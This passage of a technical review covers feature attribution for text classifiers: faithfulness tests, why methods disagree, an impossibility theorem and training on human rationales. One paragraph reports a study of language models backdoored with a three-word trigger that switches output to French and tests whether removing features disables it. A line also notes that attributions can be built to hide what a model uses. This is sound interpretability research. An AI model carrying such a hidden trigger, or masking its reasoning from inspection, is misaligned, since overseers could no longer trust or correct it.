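They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a classifier with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not people had been warned about possible shortcuts. Only the people who had been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. TCAV tests how much a network depends on a concept chosen in advance.

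Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information that people can't see. They trained a second network on explanations from 140 classifiers known to have or lack a shortcut, to tell from an explanation alone which kind of classifier it came from. With heatmaps of simple shapes, the network was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for random noise, against 50% for guessing. This shows that the information exists, but the method isn't practical for a developer with one suspect classifier, who has no such training set.

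Another approach is to list possible shortcuts first. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asks it for surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. The language model writes each pattern as a rule that a program can check on any text. Researchers can then edit texts to test whether the pattern affects the classifier. This can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, but only if the language model proposes them.

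### Intervening on internal features

Attribution methods can also score the numbers inside a network. These scores are easier to check, because researchers can change an internal number directly and measure the effect on the output. Gradient scores do not always match the measured effect. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared a gradient estimate with the measured effect of replacing the outputs of one type of layer in GPT-2 Large. The correlation was 0.006, but it rose to 0.956 when they replaced the gradients with the propagation rules of layer-wise relevance propagation.

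Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's internal numbers into a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given text. A feature can reliably signal something without controlling the network's response to it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained to switch from English to French after a three-word trigger phrase. In the larger model, two types of autoencoder each produced features that detected the trigger perfectly. Switching off the selected features reduced the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points for one type, but by at most 6 points for the other.

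In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested whether attributions can identify the features that affect a model's output. They used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features on SST-2 sentences. They trained two simple classifiers, called probes, to predict sentiment from the features at the last token, and computed attributions for the probes. They then increased one feature at a time in GPT-2 itself and measured how much the gap between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

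The table shows rank correlations between average attributions and measured effects for 116 features. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (identical here) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
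| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The attributions weakly predicted the size of an effect and did not predict its direction. With the neural probe, the three methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they have found the features with real effects. Even the significant results are fragile, because none of the 150 tests survived correction when the researchers drew random sets of 20 features ten times.

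The experiment is a harsh test because it checks attributions that explain the probe against interventions that measure GPT-2. An attribution could describe the probe perfectly and still fail if GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probe.

The failure on direction also has a simpler explanation, at least for the linear probe. A feature's average attribution there equals

probe weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the reference sentences)

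Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets should be close to 0, and its sign is mostly chance. Multiplying the weight by this difference makes the sign of the result mostly chance too, although the sign of the weight alone predicted the direction of the effect fairly well. Attributions for individual sentences avoid this averaging, but among features active in a sentence, they correlated only weakly with the direction of the effect, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one.

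In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed planted evidence by either adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then checked whether the changed features got higher scores than randomly chosen ones. SHAP ranked a changed feature above a random one 79% of the time after insertions but only 52% after deletions, where chance is 50%. They infer that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence.

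The design of the edits may account for much of that difference. The added clause put the sentiment word next to the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. A single average ranking, used for every sentence, also scored 79% on the insertions. The added clauses all had the same form, so they may have activated many of the same features each time, and a method could find those features without responding to the individual sentence.

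## Why attributions disagree and what they cannot prove

Two attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction without either being in error. For the two-word classifier, f = min(1, x1 + x2), and the text with both words, the methods described so far give these scores:

| Method | "dull" | "boring" | Question the scores answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the output change if one word's input changes slightly? |
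| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | How far does the output fall if one word goes and the other stays? |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | How does the rise from 0 to 1 divide between the words if both come in gradually together? |
| SHAP | ½ | ½ | How much does a word add on average, over both orders of adding them? |
| LIME | 1 | 1 | Which coefficients best predict the output on the shortened texts? |

The LIME row is for the simplified version, which was fitted only to the shortened texts. Each row is correct for a different question, so the right score depends on what the reader wants to know.

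Sarpong and Commey therefore think that "which of two explanations is correct?" is usually an ill-posed question. A score depends on what replaces a removed word, which baseline the method uses and which altered texts count as nearby, so people who disagree about scores are often disagreeing about those choices.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight methods, including all five in the table, fit a simple function to the classifier in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. The paper also proved that no method can be best in every neighbourhood. In the two-word classifier, for example, the constant 1 fits perfectly for small changes to the full text but is wrong about the empty text. The function x1 + x2 fits perfectly on all three shortened texts,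 including the empty one, but is wrong about the full text.

Attribution methods can also disagree because their scores measure different quantities. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that gradients are not a suitable reference for judging methods that divide the output among the inputs. For example, if f(x) = 3x, the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, the gradient is 3 but the input's share of the output is 6.

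Other disagreements come from approximation error, such as when LIME uses too few samples or integrated gradients uses too few points on the path. Using more samples or points reduces these disagreements, but not those that arise because the methods define attribution differently.

Faithfulness tests don't settle the matter, because they involve similar choices. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the fall in output that the scores predict for a change to the input and the fall that actually happens. For the two-word classifier, the squared errors are:

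| Words deleted | Actual fall | Scores of 0 and 0 | Scores of ½ and ½ | Scores of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | ¼ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient's scores of zero do better on a test that deletes one word at a time, while the scores of one half do better on a test that deletes both words. The paper argues that the test has to be chosen according to how the explanation will be used. Its example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, listing the principal reasons for the refusal. Even there, the legal setting justifies only some of the choices.

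### How much methods disagree in practice

Pruthi and colleagues measured the disagreement on their sentiment classifier. Each method highlighted 10% of the tokens, and the table gives the share of highlighted tokens that each pair of methods had in common. Random highlights would have a share of 0.10 in common with any method's.

| | Gradient times input | LIME | DeepLIFT | Layer conductance | Integrated gradients | Attention |
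|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| LIME | | | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepLIFT | | | | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer conductance | | | | | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | | | | | | 0.24 |

The average overlap across all pairs of methods is 0.21. Only layer conductance and integrated gradients, which are closely related, have an overlap near one half. LIME's overlap with every other method is close to chance, though this may be partly because it used few samples in this experiment.

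Two methods can have low overlap and still highlight the same decisive words. In a review of 230 tokens, each method has to highlight 23, even if only a few matter. If two methods both picked the two most important tokens and chose the other 21 at random, they would share about 17% of their highlighted tokens, slightly more than LIME and integrated gradients did.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared complete rankings. They trained an LSTM with attention and DistilBERT on five datasets and explained 500 test texts from each. The table gives Kendall's τ for some pairs of methods. Grad-SHAP estimates Shapley values with a procedure based on integrated gradients.

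| Pair of methods | IMDb: LSTM | IMDb: DistilBERT | SST-2: LSTM | SST-2: DistilBERT | SNLI: LSTM | SNLI: DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

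The average τ was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding attention and pairs of methods as closely related as the last one. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.43 means that two methods put a random pair of tokens in the same order about 71% of the time, and a τ of 0.11 means about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was also lower on tasks that compare two sentences than on film reviews. These figures cover every token, so they too depend heavily on how the methods rank words that hardly matter.

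*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) again reported low correlations, especially for a Transformer. In text summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT on one dataset, but only 0.1 between attention and LIME.

### Whether agreement is evidence

Some researchers have treated agreement between attribution methods as a sign of quality. According to Neely and colleagues, one influential study judged attention partly by its correlation with gradient and occlusion scores, and later papers presented higher correlation as evidence of better explanations. Neely and colleagues object that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many different rankings could be equally faithful. Without a known correct ranking, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar.

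A user could instead compute several attributions and trust whatever most of them agree on. Majority agreement is good evidence when the methods are usually right and their errors are independent, but attribution methods often share parts of their calculations. The result also depends on which methods the user includes. For the two-word classifier, two methods give 0, two give ½ and one gives 1. Adding gradient times input would make 0 the most common value, and adding Grad-SHAP instead would make it ½.

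Some agreement follows from the axioms alone. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, studied methods that are complete and linear and give a score of 0 to any feature the model ignores. If such a method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, its scores are

gradient × (input − baseline) + a remainder

and the remainder is at most proportional to the model's curvature. On a nearly linear classifier, all these methods must therefore give nearly the same scores. This may be one reason for the higher agreement on the LSTM, although Neely and colleagues did not measure how close either network was to linear.

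Experiments give mixed evidence on whether an attribution method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be wrong. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tested this directly and found that the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased. But in Bastings and colleagues' planted-token tests on BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient sometimes found nearly all the tokens when LIME and integrated gradients both missed many. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, three methods agreed fairly well with each other, but all failed to predict the direction of a feature's effect.

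Disagreement is still a useful warning. If two methods score the same word with opposite signs, a user should find out what each score measures before relying on either.

### An impossibility theorem

People often use an attribution to infer how a model would respond to a change in one feature. A loan applicant might take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would improve their chance of approval. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that this inference can be no better than guessing (published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024).

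They treat the inference as a test. Fix an input, a feature and a range on either side of the feature's current value. Within that range, the output might rise with the feature or fall with it. The user sees only the attribution and has to say which. Specificity is the probability of saying "rising" when the model is rising, and sensitivity is the probability of saying "falling" when it is falling. Each is the figure for the worst model of its kind. The theorem states that

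specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and says "falling" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already reaches this limit. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays flat".

The theorem has these conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.
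- The feature varies continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include either behaviour within the range, joined to simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Models with one feature are enough to show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises steadily to 2 at x = 2/3, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and continues downwards. Model C starts at 3, falls to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and then matches A.

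| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −2 | +1 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. A and B therefore both get an attribution of 1, even though raising x to 1.1 raises A to 1.1 and lowers B to 0.7. A and C behave identically near the input, but their attributions have opposite signs.

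The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues fixes the model's behaviour near the input but leaves its behaviour between there and the baseline free, so that behaviour can always be chosen to produce any desired score. One such model gets that score from every complete and linear method at once, so agreement between integrated gradients and SHAP does not guard against a misleading score.

Under the theorem, methods that have both completeness and linearity cannot, in general, support a particular kind of inference. Later papers sometimes misreport this. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of desirable properties together.

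### What the theorem leaves standing

The guarantee fails for the worst model in a very large set, but attributions may be much more reliable for a trained classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they proved that under certain baselines the sign of the attribution doesn't match the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time.

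They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. They ran no experiments on text.

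The theorem doesn't cover linear models, where all these methods recover the model's behaviour exactly, or plain gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change.

Applying the theorem to text requires some care. The numbers in an embedding are continuous, so it does apply to small changes in them. But readers usually want to know what would happen without a word, and a word is either present or absent. If a classifier used only one word, a complete attribution would equal the effect of deleting it, provided that the baseline matched the deletion. The difficulty returns when words interact. These three classifiers all output 1 when both words are present and 0 when neither is:

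| Classifier | Formula | Scores from integrated gradients and SHAP | Fall in output if "dull" goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either word | min(1, x1 + x2) | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| Adds the words up | (x1 + x2) / 2 | ½ and ½ | ½ |
| Needs both words | max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | ½ and ½ | 1 |

The scores are identical, so they can't tell a reader what deleting "dull" would do. Running the classifier once without "dull" would.

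Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach: define the question precisely, then query the model until the answer is clear. To find out whether a feature matters within a range, a user can try n random values and report a dependence if the output changes at any of them. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature, the range has width δ and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε, then the probability of detecting it is at least

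1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

When 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.1, 22 queries are enough for 90%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and an example with ten features takes about 20,000 queries. Questions about text can need far fewer. To learn whether "horror" affects the label of one review, a user can replace it with a few other genres and compare the outputs, although the answer covers only those replacements.

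### Changing the axioms, the scores or the models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau blame the axioms. They find completeness too restrictive when combined with the rule that unused features score 0, and keep only linearity. They first assign scores to functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build the scores for other models from these. One version scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. In the two-word classifier, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, "dull" and "boring" each score 1. But a word that the classifier ignores would score 5/6, the overall average output, so a reader would have to compare scores with that average instead of with 0.

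Another response is to give up on one score per word. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, proved that single-feature scores cannot reproduce even some simple functions in which features interact, while scores for groups of features can. The two-word classifier needs three groups:

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| "dull" | 1 |
| "boring" | 1 |
| "dull" and "boring" together | −1 |

Adding the scores of every group that is fully present gives the right output for all four texts. No pair of single-word scores can do this. The lowest possible total absolute error over the four texts is 1, and LIME's scores of 1 and 1 and SHAP's ½ and ½ both reach it. The practical drawback of groups is that their number roughly doubles with each added word. You et al. train a network to choose a small number of groups and then predict from those groups alone. The scores are therefore faithful to the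 new combined model, which may not behave like the original classifier.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the negative results to more methods and identify conditions under which explanations help. They consider all the models that a user thinks possible and that make the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. A gradient fails even this weak test when the possible models include all differentiable functions, because a function can bend sharply in a tiny region around the input, changing its gradient there without changing its predictions on any given sample of other inputs. SHAP fails in the same way when the possible models include decision trees of any depth.

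Gradients and SHAP become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough. It is enough to know that the gradient is bounded and cannot change too quickly from one input to the next or, for SHAP, that the trees have limited depth. The proofs, revised in November 2026, concern tabular data. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying information about the model's stability alongside explanations, since users can infer more about nearby inputs from a gradient if they know how fast it can change.

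An adversarial developer can also build a model whose attributions hide what it uses.

Attributions can also change when a classifier is retrained, a problem Caraker and colleagues analyse for strongly correlated features. Suppose "dull" and "boring" nearly always appear together in the training reviews. One training run might produce a classifier that relies more on "dull", and a run with a different random seed might produce one that relies more on "boring". Any fixed ranking of the two words is then wrong for one of the classifiers. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores. The average describes what models trained on this data tend to use, but the deployed classifier may rely almost entirely on one of the two words.

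## What human rationales add

Most of the methods covered so far exist because marked evidence is scarce. Where human rationales are available, researchers use them to score explanations, to train classifiers that rely on the marked words, and to train models that find evidence for a reader. Scoring does not change the classifier, but it measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches the human rationale. Training on rationales produces a different classifier, and a model that finds evidence may reveal nothing about how the classifier reached its label.

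### Agreement with annotators

Attribution methods score every token, so researchers often measure agreement by average precision or the closely related area under the precision-recall curve. For average precision, they rank the tokens by score. At each token that people marked, they compute the share of tokens up to and including it that people marked, then average these shares. If a text has two marked tokens and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the share of the text that people marked, so 0.45 could be good on one dataset and no better than chance on another.

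If a classifier relies on a shortcut such as the word "horror", a faithful explanation should differ from the annotators' markings. *QUACKIE* (2020) argues that evaluation against human labels is inherently biased towards plausibility. Agreement with those labels would be evidence of faithfulness if the classifier used the same words as people, but the explanation is meant to show whether it does.

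Annotators also mark evidence for the true label, which is the wrong standard when the classifier predicts another one. In a *UNIREX* (2021) user study, one model's highlights agreed well with human marks, but five annotators guessed its predictions correctly only 41% of the time. The model often predicted the wrong label while highlighting the words for the right one. The annotators also named the true label less often when shown the human marks (81% of texts) than when shown no highlights (92%).

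The amount of training data can affect the two properties differently. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary fine-tuned classifiers with prompt-based ones, which predict a missing word after the text, such as "great" in "It was great". The training sets ranged from eight examples to the full dataset. With little data, explanations of the prompt-based models agreed better with people. As the data grew, the fine-tuned models caught up until the difference was no longer significant.

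In the masking test, explanations from a sampling estimate of Shapley values were more faithful for the fine-tuned models than for the prompt-based ones at every training size. With little training data, however, the prompt-based models' explanations agreed more with human rationales. Zhou and colleagues also ran a small test on 100 e-SNLI examples with Vicuna, an open language model. Attention agreed with human rationales slightly less than random scores did (0.43 against 0.48), but it did better than integrated gradients in the masking test (0.02 against 0.05, where lower is better).

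### Training a classifier on rationales

The usual way to train on rationales is to add a term to the training objective:

loss = classification loss + λ × rationale loss

The second term penalises a classifier that does not rely on the marked words, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* uses attention regularization, as the tests with students did, and takes human marks as the highlights. Its experiments covered 14 tasks and four models: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. Training on rationales raised the average F1 on six to eight tasks per model, but the gain was consistent in only about ten of the 56 combinations of task and model.

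Human rationales helped most clearly when BERT recognised arguments on topics absent from its training data. Its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. This makes sense if rationales discourage a classifier from using topic words, which stop being useful when the topic changes. By the same reasoning, rationales can lower accuracy on familiar data, where topic words are still useful.

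Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, gave the two terms weights that add up to 1 and fitted classifiers with different weights. Their rationale loss treats the marked words as a short text and compares it with random selections of words from the same text:

rationale loss = −log [ e^(z_marked) / (e^(z_marked) + Σ e^(z_random)) ]

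Here z is the logit of the correct class. If z is 2 for the marked words, and 1 and 0 for two random selections, the loss is 0.41. If training raises z for the marked words to 4, the loss falls to 0.07.

The table shows how some of the chosen classifiers differed from those trained without rationales. Changes in accuracy and agreement are in percentage points, and agreement is measured on LIME's explanations. A negative change in sufficiency is an improvement.

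| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy | Agreement | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain, BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain, linear model on TF-IDF | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Tweets, DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

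For the neural classifiers, accuracy fell by less than one point, but the gains in agreement were small too. Resck and colleagues chose these classifiers by eye from results on the test data, so some of the smallest gains may be due to chance. The improvement in sufficiency is also hard to interpret. Their training shows the classifier marked words in isolation, and the sufficiency test uses similar fragments, so the score may have improved only because the classifier was trained on this kind of input.

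Researchers disagree about whether plausibility is a proper goal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing it an ethical issue, because people also use explanations to justify and persuade. Resck and colleagues reply that they never train the explainer to convince anyone. They change how the classifier decides and leave the explainer, LIME, unchanged.

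That reply also shows that the approach is limited, because the explanation describes a new classifier. Suppose a bank's auditor asks why a classifier rejected an application last year. Retraining on rationales may produce a classifier with more acceptable reasons, but those reasons do not explain last year's decision, even if both classifiers give the same label.

### UNIREX

*UNIREX* trains for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility together:

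loss = classification loss + α_f × faithfulness loss + α_p × plausibility loss

An extractor scores the tokens, and the plausibility loss trains it to predict the human marks. The faithfulness loss trains the classifier for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both calculated for the correct class. In the version with two separate networks, the extractor learns only from the human marks, so it highlights what a person would, and training adjusts the classifier to match those highlights.

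Across five datasets, the best version beat the strongest competing methods by an average of 32.9% on a composite of the three goals. This composite places each method on a scale between the worst and best methods in the comparison, so the figure depends on which methods the researchers included. The results on SST are easier to interpret:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement | Accuracy |
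|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ordinary classifier | 0.119 | 0.258 | – | 93.81 |
| *UNIREX*, two networks | 0.319 | 0.167 | 0.858 | 93.81 |
| Faithfulness loss with integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 0.481 | 92.97 |
| Faithfulness loss with human marks | 0.232 | 0.249 | 1.000 | 93.81 |
| Faithfulness loss with unmarked words | 0.242 | 0.357 | 0.205 | 93.47 |
| Faithfulness loss with random scores | 0.171 | 0.327 | 0.449 | 94.05 |

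*UNIREX* improved both faithfulness scores without reducing accuracy. However, the researchers ran integrated gradients with three points on the path instead of the default 50 to save computation.

The last two rows give a stronger reason for caution. After faithfulness training, even random scores had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients on the ordinary classifier. Highlighting words people had left unmarked did about as well on this measure as highlighting the marked ones. The classifier may have learned to lower its confidence whenever words are missing, which would raise comprehensiveness whatever the explanation highlights. This response to missing words would also worsen sufficiency, as happened in both rows. So a deletion score can rise without the explanation improving, as in Hsia and colleagues' experiment.

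*UNIREX* needs few rationales to become plausible. With marks on only 0.5% of the SST training texts, agreement was still about 0.75.

### Finding evidence with few annotations

To find evidence for a reader, Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues combined many labelled texts with a few marked ones by splitting the task in two:

p(label, evidence | text) = p(label | text) × p(evidence | label, text)

The classifier learns the first factor from every labelled text. A tagger learns the second from the marked texts, labelling each token as evidence or not. Both use the same BERT network, so the tagger benefits from what the classifier learns. A model that instead extracts evidence first and classifies from it can train only on the marked texts if both steps need supervision.

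On film reviews, with 1,200 marked texts, the token-level F1 scores were:

| Method | F1 against human marks |
|---|---|
| Highest attention, no marked texts | 27.7 |
| Tagger without the classification task | 42.6 |
| Attention trained on the marks | 43.1 |
| Classifier and tagger together | 46.3 |

Most of the improvement came from having any human-marked evidence. The combined method worked best with more than about 100 marked reviews, while training the attention weights worked best with fewer because it adds no new parameters. On a second task, finding propaganda in news sentences, the combined method scored 41.2 and trained attention scored 34.2.

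The tagger can also look for evidence for a label the classifier rejected. In the review that disputes the critics, it can pick out "an enjoyable movie and a good time" for positive and "this movie is unfunny and dreadfully boring" for negative. Seeing both helps a reader judge an uncertain prediction.

### Selecting words from labels alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, replaced annotators with general requirements for a good rationale. One network selects words and another predicts from the selection, as in the later REKD. They train together to minimise

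cost = prediction error + λ1 × words selected + λ2 × switches

A switch is a point where the text passes from selected to unselected words or back. Six consecutive words in the middle of a text have two switches, while six separate words have 12. With λ2 set to twice λ1, as in the beer-review experiments, the penalty for the separate words is three times as large, so the network learns to select phrases.

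They trained on beer reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell, then checked the selected words against 994 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 80.6% for an attention model. For smell, the figures were 95.1% and 88.4%. This measures whether the words concern the right aspect, but not whether they justify the rating.

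These results depended on careful preparation of the data. Ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a network could predict a beer's appearance rating from words about its smell. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on reviews in which the ratings were less closely related, and left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50%. They could do this because they knew which aspects might be confused. If a shortcut were unknown, training on the labels would reward the network for selecting it, and there would be no human-marked words to reveal the mistake. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that spurious correlations are a risk in this kind of training even when the dataset is clean.

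Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a single model that classifies the whole text and scores every token for every class in the same pass. During training, each score m, between 0 and 1, produces two altered versions of the token's embedding:

kept = m × token + (1 − m) × padding

removed = (1 − m) × token + m × padding

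The same model then classifies both altered texts. Training adjusts the scores so that the model predicts the right label from the kept text but not from the removed text. Training does not teach the model to classify the altered texts, so the model cannot learn to encode the label in its selections, which is a risk with REKD. Each score also affects its neighbours, which favours longer phrases like those people mark.

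The table compares the method with others on film reviews and on abstracts about invasive species. Comprehensiveness here is averaged over deletions of 5% to 95% of the tokens.

| Method | Reviews: agreement | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Abstracts: agreement | Abstracts: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.191 |
| LIME | 0.379 | 0.603 | 0.272 | 0.406 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.376 | 0.484 | 0.315 | 0.538 |
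| Shapley value sampling | 0.442 | 0.827 | 0.309 | 0.587 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 0.516 | 0.210 | 0.272 | 0.367 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß's method | 0.567 | 0.851 | 0.445 | 0.697 |
| Trained on human marks | 0.670 | 0.638 | 0.557 | 0.396 |

The new method came closest to the model trained on human marks and had the highest comprehensiveness, without losing classification accuracy. But its training objective resembles the deletion test, which gives it an advantage. On the abstracts, its sufficiency was worse than that of integrated gradients (0.088 against 0.030).

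Closer agreement with human rationales again did not mean higher comprehensiveness. On film reviews, Lei and colleagues' method matched human rationales better than LIME did but had lower comprehensiveness than random scores. Brinner and Zarrieß acknowledge that agreement is not guaranteed when a model makes predictions differently from people. If their model relied on a shortcut, it should highlight the shortcut, but someone would still have to recognize it as one.

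### Attributions as training signals

Attributions can also take the place of human marks in the rationale loss. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains RoBERTa to match target scores for each word:

loss = classification loss + β × (target scores − RoBERTa's own scores)²

RoBERTa's own scores come from integrated gradients. The targets combine integrated gradients from an earlier RoBERTa, LIME scores from the larger model Llama-3-8B, and scores from a new method, CAP. Like LIME, CAP masks words and fits a linear model to Llama's outputs, but its prompt lists all the classes so that the scores reflect what distinguishes one class from another.

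On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' messages sorted into 77 types of request, the combined targets raised accuracy from 92.63% to 93.51%. On messages altered to mislead the classifier, accuracy rose from 70.29% to 84.97%, but this gain is less certain. To alter the messages, the researchers used CAP to find classes with similar keywords, then had GPT-4o add or substitute words from the competing class. Using CAP to choose the classes may favour a model trained on its scores, and replacing a message's main keywords can change which label is correct.

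With this kind of training, the new model can learn errors in the target scores. Integrated gradients reproduce the biases of the earlier RoBERTa. LIME often highlights words shared by several classes, mostly ones that ordinary training already confused. For a request to set an alarm, it may highlight "set" and "alarm". A model trained to rely on those words could then misread a question about whether an alarm is set, where the important word is "check". A person might have highlighted "check", but the training data contains only the scores.
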